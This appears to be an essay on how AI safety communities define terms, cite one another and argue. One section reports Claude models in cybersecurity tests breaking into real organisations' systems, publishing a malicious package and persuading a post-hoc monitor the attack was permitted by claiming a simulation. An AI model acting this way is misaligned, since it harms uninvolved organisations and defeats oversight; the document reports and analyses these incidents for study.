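A hospital that paid for "assurance" of its dose adviser could therefore receive either of two things, depending on who supplied it. A safety engineer would supply an argument, supported by test results, that the adviser will rarely cause a dangerous infusion rate. Someone following DeepMind's scheme would supply software that monitors the proposed doses and lets a pharmacist stop the adviser.

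The hospital needs both the monitoring software and the engineers' argument. Untested monitoring software may miss the most dangerous doses, and testing it produces the kind of evidence that engineers want. The engineers' argument can become false when the manufacturer retrains the model, and the monitor may be the first thing to reveal this.

Engineers also use "assurance" more broadly than DeepMind does. An engineer would want assurance that the specification is right, that the adviser is robust and that the monitor works, so the word applies to all three of DeepMind's areas. Ward acknowledges that the areas overlap and sees the scheme as a step towards applying safety engineering to more powerful AI.

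### Safety, security and misuse

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by intent. They define safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes, and security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations.

They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt it by accident, so Alice adds a checksum, which is a number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation on the message he receives and compares the results. The checksum does not stop Eve, who wants to deceive Bob, because she can change the message and calculate a new one. To stop her, Alice calculates the number from both the message and a secret key that only she and Bob know. Accidents and attacks therefore need different defences, which is a good reason to keep the two words distinct.

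Misuse is harder to classify. Lin and colleagues put some of it under safety, such as a user relying on medical advice that is wrong because of gaps in the model's training data. They put deliberate exploitation under security, such as an attacker tricking a model into ignoring its safety filters and writing malicious code. But a poisoner might ask a language model how much morphine would kill a patient and get a correct answer. Nobody has attacked the model's data, algorithms or operations, so the case doesn't fit their definition of security. The user intended the harm, so the case fits their definition of safety only if "unintended" in that definition refers to the developer's intentions.

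Other researchers define the scope of safety differently. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* leaves out malicious and careless use of a system that works correctly, so it would exclude both the poisoner and a careless nurse. Lin and colleagues would count the nurse's mistakes under safety if the mistakes were foreseeable. The 2025 International AI Safety Report includes the poisoner, because it defines safety to cover the use of AI for "nefarious purposes".

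Khlaaf distinguishes safety from security by the direction of the harm. Safety means protecting the surroundings from the system, and security means protecting the system from its surroundings. By this test, the poisoner's question is a safety problem, because the harm reaches a patient and leaves the model intact. This test is easier to apply than one based on intention, because nobody has to decide whose intentions count.

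When the intruder is an AI system, however, the direction of harm depends on who is describing it. If a model breaks into a company's computers, by Khlaaf's test the model's developer has a safety problem and the company has a security problem. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) faced this ambiguity when it announced two "security incidents" in August, so it began by explaining that outsiders had tried to get into its systems and that the announcement was not about AI agents hacking during its tests.

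### One Chinese word for both

Chinese computer scientists usually translate both "safety" and "security" as *anquan*. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *Anquan* Is the Same"), gives the example of Britain's AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to emphasise national security and crime. If both words are translated as *anquan*, the old and new names are the same in Chinese.

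In Zhao's engineering example, a safety case for a self-driving car claims that every identified hazard has a countermeasure. An attacker who gets past the check on software updates could change how the car interprets what its sensors detect. This is a security threat, but it would make the safety claim false. If the documents call both safety and security *anquan*, Zhao argues, reviewers may ask only whether the hazard analysis was complete and never request evidence about attackers.

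Zhao proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao*, a word associated with guarding people and property, for security. Existing laws and standards would keep their names. Zhao says Chinese researchers already know the difference but, without a settled word, have to explain it each time.

Zhao does not measure how often the shared word misleads reviewers. Using *anbao* would probably solve only part of the problem, because English speakers already have two words and still disagree about misuse. "Assurance", by contrast, has no settled Chinese translation.

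### Do researchers want shared definitions?

People who work on AI security want a standard taxonomy, but other things matter more to them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. A standard taxonomy ranked ninth for cost-effectiveness but was not among the ten most important priorities, which suggests that participants saw it as cheap but not urgent.

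Gekker and colleagues point out that "AI security" can mean protecting AI systems from hackers or the effects of AI on national security, and that "control" can mean steering AI in general or a particular set of guardrails. They propose a glossary that records competing definitions, surveys of how people use the words, and tests of whether new definitions improve understanding. They also warn that no glossary would resolve every disagreement.

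The participants were a small group consulted about AI security, so their ranking can't show what all four communities want. Several authors work for Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems. They disclose that some of their recommendations could bring the company business, but they don't list the taxonomy among them.

### The break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Irregular also built the tests in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into the computer systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, describes four such incidents. In each test, Claude had to retrieve secret information from a machine in a fictional scenario. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online. It was also not told which systems were off limits. As is usual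 in these tests, the models ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's products.

The four models behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real, assumed that it was part of the exercise and attacked it in four separate runs.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then got into a real security company's database, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation.
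- An internal research model decided that it was on a replica of the internet and attacked outside systems. It stopped when it realised that its target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026 after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic found this incident only in August and has studied it less.

Anthropic changed its explanation as it learned more. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, before the fourth incident was discovered, called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been misinformed, and arguably had good reason to treat what they found as simulated. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote.

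Anthropic's researchers edited the original record to make it clearer that the internet was real, then reran Mythos 5 from points in that record. The model mentioned possible harm more often but continued the attack, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that were shown single pieces of the same evidence, without the earlier history, were also much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide what it had done.

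### Four descriptions of the same events

The descriptions below are reconstructions from each community's definitions, except where they name a source.

A safety engineer would start with the loss, which is damage to organisations that had no part in the test. The hazard was a model instructed to attack computers, running on a machine that could reach real ones. Both companies wrongly believed the machine was offline, so nobody closed the connection, and the instructions gave the model a reason to dismiss signs that its targets were real. An engineer could call this a common-cause failure, because one mistake weakened two safeguards.

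One fix would be to check the isolation before every test and add barriers that don't depend on it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) adopts much of this approach. In it, the company admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. It now asks its partners to confirm that the test machine is sealed, that the exercise is solvable and that a live monitor can stop it. It also tells them to phrase limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). An order still applies if the isolation fails and makes the claim false.

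Security specialists offered a similar reading. Simmons (2026), in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*, reported experts' view that the incident showed a need for stronger operational controls. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, compared the case with an earlier one at OpenAI, which he had described as more about containment than about an attacker.

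A trustworthy-AI researcher would ask who was answerable to the organisations that Claude attacked, which had not agreed to take part. Opus 4.7 downloaded one company's user data in bulk. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins. The researcher would describe the incidents as failures of privacy and accountability as well as safety, and would call for a written division of responsibility between Anthropic and Irregular, prompt review of the logs, a duty to notify victims and an independent audit. Anthropic has since notified those affected and given METR wide access to investigate.

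A robustness researcher would see distribution shift as the central problem. Many of Claude's training tasks are simulations, where the conclusion "this is not real" is correct. Anthropic suggests that this may have biased its models towards the same conclusion whenever they were uncertain. A reliability researcher would add that the internal model's decision to stop was not dependable, because it continued the attack in most reruns. Both would propose testing each model many times on exercises that are misconfigured or impossible. Anthropic later built such a test, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

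Alignment researchers would say that the models pursued the task in a way their developer did not want. Anthropic's September assessment argues this and names two faults, biased reasoning (interpreting evidence to justify continuing) and recklessness. The fix is to reward a model in training for stopping when it meets a legitimate obstacle. Anthropic had early versions of this training for Mythos 5 but left it out of the released model, partly because employees found the model more usable without it. Anthropic now calls that decision a mistake.

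### Which repairs would have prevented the break-ins?

Proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, as Anthropic also believes, because the models used a connection that was already open and did not have to break out. A live monitor would probably have prevented them too. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch this behaviour, although it built them after the first incidents came to light.

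Telling the models which systems were off limits would have helped in some cases. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. It is less clear that this would have helped with Mythos 5, because it took a lot of evidence to stop it.

Better alignment training would have made the break-ins less likely. In a later experiment, Anthropic gave a half-trained version of Mythos 5 more of this training. Its average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. That is a real improvement, but not enough to justify leaving the connection open. The 30% rate for newer models also suggests the problem remains, though those models were in a simulation and their output identified it as one before they acted.

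Robustness testing could have helped only by giving Anthropic a reason to delay the exercises or add barriers. Prompt review of the logs would have come too late to prevent the January incident. It might have prevented the other three, which date from April or later, if it had led someone to find the open connection.

Anthropic also had a monitor that reviews records after the event, which is assurance in DeepMind's sense, but it did not yet have assurance in the sense of justified confidence that the monitor would catch behaviour like that in the Mythos 5 incident. When Anthropic tried the monitor on that incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written claims that it was in a simulation had led the monitor to classify the attack as permitted. With those claims removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

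Isolating a model cannot fix the problem when the model needs the internet for its work. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests, in which testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

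## Do the communities cite and work with one another?

As far as anyone has measured, the communities don't cite or work with one another much. The largest studies divide researchers into only two camps, AI safety and AI ethics, and find that members of each mostly co-author papers within their own camp and seldom discuss the other's ideas. The ethics camp roughly matches the trustworthy-AI community, while the safety camp mixes alignment researchers with robustness and reliability researchers. The data include almost no safety engineers.

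### Who writes papers with whom?

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning and AI in general, and five cover language processing. The other three are FAccT, AIES and a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

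Roytburg and Miller found papers by searching for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to remove papers whose main contribution was outside both fields, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

They called a paper pure safety if it contained only safety terms, pure ethics if it contained only ethics terms, and mixed if it contained both. They labelled authors the same way, using all of each author's papers. They then dropped authors with only one paper and linked any two of the remaining 4,564 who had written a paper together.

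Of these links, 83.1% joined two authors from the same camp. Among links involving safety authors, 73.5% were between two safety authors, and among links involving ethics authors, 68.2% were between two ethics authors. Both percentages are lower than the overall one because a link between the camps is counted once for each camp but only once in the total. For example, if there were 100 links between safety authors, 77 between ethics authors and 36 between the camps, then 177 of the 213 links (83.1%) would be within a camp. Safety authors would have 136 links, 100 of them (73.5%) with each other, and ethics authors would have 113, 77 of them (about 68%) with each other.

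These proportions allow for only two groups, but 2,328 of the 4,564 authors (51%) were mixed, 1,233 were pure safety and 1,003 were pure ethics. Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they counted links that involve mixed authors, but they probably assigned each mixed author to the nearer camp. Pure authors have written only pure papers from their own camp, so a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together. Counting only pure authors would therefore have given 100%.

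By chance, about half of all links would stay within a camp. If the 1,233 pure safety and 1,003 pure ethics authors chose partners at random, the expected share would be

(1,233 / 2,236)² + (1,003 / 2,236)² ≈ 0.51

or 51%. The real sizes of the camps depend on where the mixed authors went, but the published percentages lead to the same answer. In the example above, safety authors hold 236 of the 426 ends of links, or 55%, and 0.55² + 0.45² is also about 0.51. So 83.1% is well above what random mixing would produce.

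### How much of the gap comes from the method?

The method itself produces some of the difference between 51% and 83%, because it assigns authors to camps using the same papers that link them. Two people whose only papers are the two they wrote together always end up in the same camp, whatever the papers were about. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels at random, but this doesn't remove the effect. A stricter test would label each researcher by something else, such as their department or the papers they wrote without the co-author in question.

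In Roytburg and Miller's detailed results, the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. The paper's claim that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the two camps should therefore refer to authors, not papers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 86.4%. A few people with many co-authors connect much of this network however one divides it, so we can learn little about safety and ethics in particular from the 88.1% figure.

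The distances between researchers also suggest that the safety and ethics camps are not completely isolated from each other. Roytburg and Miller measured the share of researcher pairs connected by a chain of at most five co-authorship links. The share was 16.9% for pairs with one researcher from each camp, compared with 21.5% under random labels. It was 23.6% for pairs within safety and 15.0% for pairs within ethics, so ethics researchers were slightly less likely to be linked this closely to one another than to safety researchers.

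### Who is in the "safety" camp?

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) makes it possible to break down the work that Roytburg and Miller counted as safety research. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. They defined AI safety more narrowly than Roytburg and Miller did, as work to align, interpret or secure highly capable systems, and put general work on reliability and explanation in a separate category. The table shows how they classified papers that both studies covered.

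| Roytburg and Miller's label | Papers | Safety of highly capable systems | Reliability and explanation | Ethics | Other machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1,882 | 27.3% | 31.0% | 9.6% | 32.1% |
| Ethics | 2,091 | 4.7% | 4.5% | 81.1% | 9.6% |

The two studies largely agree about ethics. But only about a quarter of the "safety" papers are close to alignment research, and slightly more belong to robustness and reliability research. Most of the rest are ordinary machine-learning papers that use safety vocabulary in another sense, such as to describe a program that learns cautiously. The 83.1% figure can't show whether alignment researchers work with robustness researchers, because a joint paper by the two counts as a link within one camp.

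The narrower definition also classifies some work oddly. Silva and Oduro count research on altered inputs as reliability when the model recognises images, but as safety when it is a language model. A robustness researcher who switched from image recognition to language models would therefore move to a different field, even if they used the same methods.

### Do they mention each other's work?

Researchers can learn from each other's papers without writing any together. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citation because it shows direct collaboration, and because a citation can mean anything from agreement to politeness. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) comes closer to measuring what researchers read. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh gathered 1,775 ethics papers from FAccT and AIES and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories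 and individual researchers. They then used a language model to record whether each paper referred to the other field.

Seventy-five percent of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field. Most of the references were brief. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 95.4% of all papers as "disengaged", meaning that the papers neither discussed the other field's positions in any depth nor tried to combine the two fields' concerns. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 placed the two sets of concerns side by side, 59 seriously tried to connect them, and 32 attacked the other field's approach. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to attack.

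Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their scores show only that a discussion is missing. A paper on how the dose adviser handles noisy blood readings may leave out discrimination because the question never came up. If ethics papers on privacy also rarely discuss ethics papers on working conditions, much of the 95.4% reflects how narrow most research papers are.

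The figures for the small groups are also uncertain. When the researchers scored 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the language model was at first only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

Robustness researchers appear to have the least contact with the other side. About 20% of the disengaged papers covered robustness against attackers, but none of the 59 papers that connected the fields did, nor did any of the 32 that attacked the other side. The papers that connected the fields often discussed which values a system should follow and how it could learn them.

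### Citation maps and misleading keywords

Two older studies used citations directly. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, maintains a map of science that groups papers into clusters by who cites whom. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) searched an early version of this map and found eight relevant clusters, totaling 15,197 papers. Three were about robustness, two about understanding how models work, and three about systems that learn their goals from people.

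"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was written to link AI safety to ordinary machine learning, but it was in none of the eight clusters. The map placed it in a separate alignment cluster of 1,268 papers and books, together with Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The largest robustness cluster had 4,406 papers, almost all about adversarial examples.

Research on learning goals from people was mostly done in robotics, and Toner and Acharya thought that much of it aimed to make robots respond better to individual users rather than to make AI safer. Alignment researchers now rely on methods developed partly by people with other purposes. The map predates August 2021, and ChatGPT has since made alignment training part of commercial products, so the clusters may look quite different today.

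In *Who Cares About Trust?*, Toney and Probasco (2023) used a later version of the map, which included papers published up to 2021. For each of 13 terms from NIST's list of what makes AI trustworthy, they counted the citation clusters that contained at least one AI paper using the term.

| Term | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Reliability | 15,103 |
| Safety | 9,120 |
| Robustness | 8,758 |
| Transparency | 1,867 |
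| Fairness | 958 |
| Accountability | 608 |

"Reliability" appears in almost 16 times as many clusters as "fairness". Toney and Probasco conclude that researchers throughout AI use "reliability", "safety" and "robustness" as general measures of a good system, whereas "fairness" is closer to the name of a research topic. Two people who write "fairness" in an abstract are more likely to read the same papers than two people who write "reliability".

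A keyword search can make a community look bigger and more united than it is. In earlier work, CSET found that a search for AI papers on "safety" also returns papers about using AI to check whether cyclists wear helmets. The search can also miss relevant papers, such as one on corrupted training data that uses none of the 13 search terms. Toney and Probasco reduced both problems by looking for whole clusters of papers in which at least a quarter used one of the terms, and found 18 such clusters.

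Roytburg and Miller had the same difficulty when they tested their keywords on 225 papers they had labelled by hand. The safety terms matched 41% of the papers they should have rejected, and the ethics terms matched 56%, so Roytburg and Miller added a language model as a second filter. That filter can remove irrelevant papers but can't recover the ones the keywords missed, which included a fifth of the ethics papers in the test.

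### Where are the safety engineers?

None of these studies covers SAFECOMP or any other safety-engineering conference. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) come closest in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They searched two large multidisciplinary databases, followed references from 11 influential papers, and ended up with 383 papers published up to November 2023. They mapped which words occurred together in the titles and abstracts, and found four groups: human and social concerns, safe control of programs that learn by trial and error, accurate classification of noisy data, and attacks and defences.

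Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see this work as a natural extension of engineering. For example, they compare research on noisy data to reliability engineering, because both try to keep performance steady in varied conditions. The two are similar, but people can work on similar problems without reading each other's research. Their review counted words rather than references, so it can't show that machine-learning researchers had learned anything from engineers.

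The review's selection rules also made it less likely to find work by engineers. The reviewers wanted methods that apply to AI generally, so they left out papers whose contribution was specific to one field of application. This rule could easily exclude a safety case for a single product, such as the SMIRK emergency brake.

None of the studies found measures the split between all four communities. Some recent papers by alignment researchers do cite engineers' work on safety cases, but nobody has counted how common this is. Measuring the split would require collecting papers from all four communities, counting how often each community cites each of the other three, and comparing those counts with what would be expected given the size of each literature. Without that comparison, safety engineers might seem to ignore alignment research merely because there is less of it.

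### Conferences and training

Safety and ethics researchers often publish at the same conferences, but that is not enough to bring them together. Silva and Oduro found that 97.1% of safety papers, by their definition, appeared at general machine-learning and language-processing conferences, as did 65.8% of ethics papers. Only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers appeared at specialist ethics conferences.

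A new conference run by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI tries to combine safety and ethics, and Roytburg and Miller presented their study there. They noted that even its call for papers tended to put the two in separate tracks. Safety engineers are less likely to meet people from either group casually, because they go to their own conferences.

Training probably matters more than location, because it shapes what people accept as evidence. In Silva and Oduro's data, 94% of safety papers used automated measurements, such as benchmark scores, compared with 69% of ethics papers. About 1% of safety papers studied people, compared with 10.5% of ethics papers, and 0.8% used evidence from systems in real use, compared with 4.8% of ethics papers. A safety researcher who wanted to improve the dose adviser would probably start with a benchmark, while an ethics researcher might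 interview patients and a safety engineer might look for records of earlier overdoses. They would cite different work even if all three were trying to prevent the same injury.

These figures don't prove that training causes the separation, because researchers may choose a field whose methods they already prefer. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave open whether some of the tension between ethics and safety comes from the disciplines each field draws on rather than from disagreement about values.

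### Money, speed and online forums

The communities answer to different regulators and funders, who include military customers, technology companies and philanthropists. Researchers therefore have most reason to read about the topics their own funder or regulator will ask about. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that such factors may be the main cause of open hostility between the fields, but neither they nor the other studies measured funding.

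Large AI companies are also less connected to the rest of the field than their output would suggest. *What holds AI safety together?* (2026), by social science PhD students at Columbia University, maps the 1,815 people at 363 institutions who wrote 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers but ranked well below leading universities for how well connected they were.

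The people who linked the network often belonged to more than one institution. Authors with several affiliations made up less than 10% of all authors, but more than 60% of the quarter who most often lay on the shortest path between two other authors. Most of them had moved between universities and companies in mid-career. The students call AI safety a "trading zone", in which institutions exchange knowledge, money and computing power while staying independent.

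Readers objected that 200 papers were too few. One pointed out that a single training programme, MATS, had contributed to about 185 papers. Such programmes borrow mentors from companies, and their trainees may list a university as their employer, which would make universities look more central than they are. The students also chose the papers by hand to represent what people in the field regard as essential reading, so their map is better evidence of how established AI safety researchers work together than of how they treat outsiders.

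The fields publish at different speeds, which makes it harder for researchers to keep up with one another's work. Alignment researchers often publish first as preprints or blog posts, whereas engineers may spend years agreeing on a standard. An engineer who waits for the peer-reviewed version of an alignment paper may end up reading about a model nobody uses any more, while the engineering standard an alignment researcher wants on language-model agents may still be in draft.

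Fast publication also leaves less time for outsiders to check results. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that AI research rewards novelty and quick publication. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. One person assessed only ten papers, so the study can't establish how common such checks are, but engineers who expect independent review would have reason to hesitate before relying on the papers' results.

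Alignment researchers hold much of their discussion on two websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. They can respond to an idea there within hours, but newcomers have to learn the sites' vocabulary and know which old posts everyone else has read. Silva and Oduro, drawing on earlier research by Ahmed and colleagues, describe AI safety as a close-knit community that developed mainly outside universities, with its own terms and sources. The paper counts don't include these online discussions, so they could leave out an alignment researcher who debates engineering methods online every week but never cites an engineer in a paper.

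### People who have worked in two communities

Researchers who have moved between the communities describe both a language problem and a lack of trust. Francis Rhys Ward, who moved from safety engineering to alignment research, considered language the main problem.

A systems safety engineer who also campaigns about the risk of human extinction from AI has met more resistance. People at some AI organisations the engineer talked to seriously doubted that system safety methods could add anything to ordinary computer science. The engineer partly blames other safety professionals, many of whom assume that their methods will work on AI unchanged or refuse to accept that AI is a serious danger. The engineer thinks AI researchers are right to reject that assumption, but that some then also reject what older industries learned about accidents and organisations.

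The same engineer's daily work overlaps with alignment research more than either group's vocabulary suggests. When the engineer's team wrote requirements for an autonomous machine, they had to assume it would take every instruction literally and exploit anything they left out, so they kept revising its operational design domain to close the gaps. Alignment researchers would recognise the problem as reward hacking.

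## Which of their disputes are only about words?

If safety engineers and alignment researchers can work on the same problem under different names, some of their arguments may be only about words. A dispute is verbal if it disappears once both sides define the disputed word, and substantive if they still disagree about facts, methods or values after defining it. Many arguments are partly verbal and partly substantive.

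### A test that bans the disputed word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers borrows a trivial example from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the two always face each other with the trunk between them. One onlooker says the man goes round the squirrel, and another says he doesn't.

Chalmers's test, the method of elimination, has three steps:

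1. Forbid the disputed word, here "go round", and its synonyms.
2. Ask both sides to say what they disagree about using the words that remain.
3. If they can name a disagreement that was part of the original one and is not itself about a word, the dispute is at least partly substantive. If they can't, it was probably verbal.

If the onlookers stop using "go round", they have nothing left to argue about, because they agree that the man was north, then east, south and west of the squirrel, and that he was never behind it. Chalmers contrasts this with an argument over whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer. Without the word "murderer", people could still disagree about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife.

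When the two sides define a term differently, Chalmers suggests giving each definition its own name and asking whether the sides still disagree about anything stated in the new names.

The test is a rule of thumb, and its result applies only to the people in a given dispute, because one pair may use a sentence to argue about a word while another pair uses it to argue about a fact. The test can also fail if the ban leaves people no words for stating a real disagreement. For example, two people who disagree about whether a risk is acceptable can't say so without "acceptable", "tolerable" or any similar word. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* adds that anyone who calls a careful debate merely verbal bears a heavy burden of proof, because the charge implies that the debate was pointless.

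### Is safety part of reliability?

Rabanser and colleagues make safety one of the four dimensions of an AI agent's reliability, and Pan and colleagues keep it as one of their six. In a column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson lists common misconceptions about software, including the belief that reliability and safety are essentially the same. Her example is a reliable gun, which is safe to fire in an empty desert but not in a crowded shopping mall.

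Engineers define reliability narrowly, as performing a required function under stated conditions for a stated time. Rabanser and colleagues define it broadly, as a combination of consistency, robustness, predictability and limits on harm. Leveson could accept that safety is part of reliability in the broad sense, since that definition includes limits on harm, and Rabanser and colleagues could accept that a gun that is perfectly reliable in the narrow sense can kill a shopper. Rabanser and colleagues cite Avizienis and colleagues' 2004 taxonomy in support of the broad definition, but it treats reliability and safety as separate parts of "dependability". If they had used that word for the whole set, they and Leveson would have little to argue about.

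Whether safety is part of reliability is therefore a dispute about words. But engineers and reliability researchers still disagree about method, starting with where safety rules come from. Rabanser and colleagues check agents against rules fixed in advance, such as not exposing personal data. To assess safety, Pan and colleagues ask how probable a violation is. Both approaches cover only breaches of rules that somebody has already thought of. Leveson argues that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, and testing software against its requirements can't show that the requirements are wrong. Testers who count how often the dose adviser exceeds a maximum dose would need a hazard analysis to discover that nobody wrote a rule about units.

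They also disagree about probabilities. Rabanser and colleagues base their safety score partly on the probability of a violation. Leveson, who has examined hundreds of accident reports, writes that virtually every accident involved a system whose probabilistic assessment had shown that the accident could not or would not happen. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because systems that run without accidents produce no accident reports. Leveson's better argument is that most of these assessments include only random hardware failures, which they treat as independent, and leave out software design and human decisions.

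A factual question also remains. In *Relationship of reliability and safety*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, one participant defended the view that a system's safety is not correlated with the reliability of its components with Leveson's claim that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Another replied that a claim about all possible systems is easy to rebut, because one counterexample is enough.

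The reply exposes a gap in the argument. Smoking is neither necessary nor sufficient for lung cancer, but smokers get it far more often. Likewise, more reliable pumps might injure fewer patients on average even though some reliable pumps are dangerous. To find out, someone would have to compare injuries across many pumps, because a definition of "reliability" can't settle the question.

### Does aligning a system make it safe?

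Khlaaf argues that AI developers confuse alignment with safety. Khlaaf wrote the argument in March 2023 for the security company Trail of Bits, but it reached the preprint server arXiv only in June 2026. The systems it names, such as GPT-3 and Bard, are therefore much older than the posting date suggests. The argument has five steps:

1. Value alignment means designing an AI system so that its goals and behaviour match human values.
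2. A system requirement states what a system must do to satisfy its stakeholders' needs or intentions.
3. Those needs and intentions are subjective human values, so value alignment is one kind of system requirement.
4. Safety means keeping a system from affecting its surroundings in undesirable or harmful ways, even when it does exactly what its requirements say.
5. An aligned system can therefore be unsafe, and developers who equate the two can neglect the work of looking for harm.

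Suppose the hospital requires its dose adviser to relieve pain after surgery. The adviser could meet this requirement by proposing a morphine rate that dangerously slows a sleeping patient's breathing. A safety engineer would add a second requirement, for example that the pump must not exceed a certain rate unless a monitor is tracking the patient's breathing.

An alignment researcher would reply that the hospital obviously wanted the patient to keep breathing. The intended behaviour can include avoiding harm, so an adviser that pursues pain relief regardless of harm to the patient is not trying to do what the hospital wants. On this view, the adviser is misaligned, not aligned but unsafe.

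Khlaaf's third step doesn't rebut this reply. Which effects are "undesirable" also depends on human values, so safety as Khlaaf defines it is no less subjective than alignment. The rule about the breathing monitor is also a requirement, so calling alignment a requirement doesn't separate it from safety.

Khlaaf has a better answer. Developers can include preventing harm in their definition of alignment, but somebody must still assess the risks and provide oversight, because a complex system can meet a well-meant specification and still cause harm that nobody foresaw. For example, a hospital may want no overdoses but not know that the ward's scales report pounds while the adviser expects kilograms. A hazard analysis might reveal that mismatch.

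Without using "safety", "alignment" or their synonyms, Khlaaf and a careful alignment researcher can agree that a system may cause harm while trying to avoid it, which Christiano's definition of intent alignment allows. They can also agree that people should search for such harms before anyone connects the adviser to a pump. Their dispute was mostly about words. But a company that skips the search because its model follows instructions well disagrees with Khlaaf about method. Khlaaf is right, because the scales would still report pounds however well the model followed instructions.

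Even careful researchers may still disagree about how trained systems usually come to cause harm, which is a question of fact. Leveson's column supports Khlaaf's emphasis on requirements. Over 40 years, Leveson saw hundreds of software-related accidents and found none caused by faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. But people had specified and programmed the behaviour of most of that software. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. If such failures are common outside the laboratory, better requirements will prevent a smaller share of accidents than Leveson's experience suggests.

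Researchers may also disagree about who should search for hazards. An alignment researcher thinking about very capable future systems could argue that a system that tries to avoid harm would look for hazards itself, perhaps better than people can. A safety engineer would want at least one search that still works if the system's intentions are bad. This disagreement is about method, and the engineer's position is safer as long as nobody can verify what the system is trying to do.

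### Is AI safety a branch of safety engineering?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a definition they call the Safety Conception: a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. Research on biased doses qualifies, and so does research on systems that might escape human control. A project that explains decisions to patients only because they deserve an explanation does not qualify, because it does not aim to reduce harm.

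They contrast this with the Engineering Conception, by which work counts as AI safety to the extent that it applies the distinctive methods of safety engineering to AI. They describe these methods as identifying hazards, analysing how likely each one is and recommending ways to reduce the risk. Much technical research fits, including work on robustness and calibration. But they think the Engineering Conception wrongly leaves out several kinds of work that also aim to reduce harm:

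- theories about whether intelligent agents with very different goals would all tend to accumulate resources
- attempts to estimate the risk from such agents
- philosophical work on what alignment should mean
- proposals to license AI models according to the computing power used to train them

Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that research on goal misgeneralisation, such as the CoinRun experiment, counts as identifying and analysing hazards. An engineer could reply that a theory that agents tend to accumulate resources also identifies a hazard, that an estimate of the risk is a risk analysis, and that a licence is a way to reduce risk. Of the four kinds of work they describe, only the philosophy would then fall clearly outside engineering.

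Harding and Kirk-Giannini could answer that an abstract argument about agents is not a recognisable engineering method, even if it points to a hazard. But then the two sides would be arguing about the word "engineering", and they would have to repeat Chalmers's test without using that word either.

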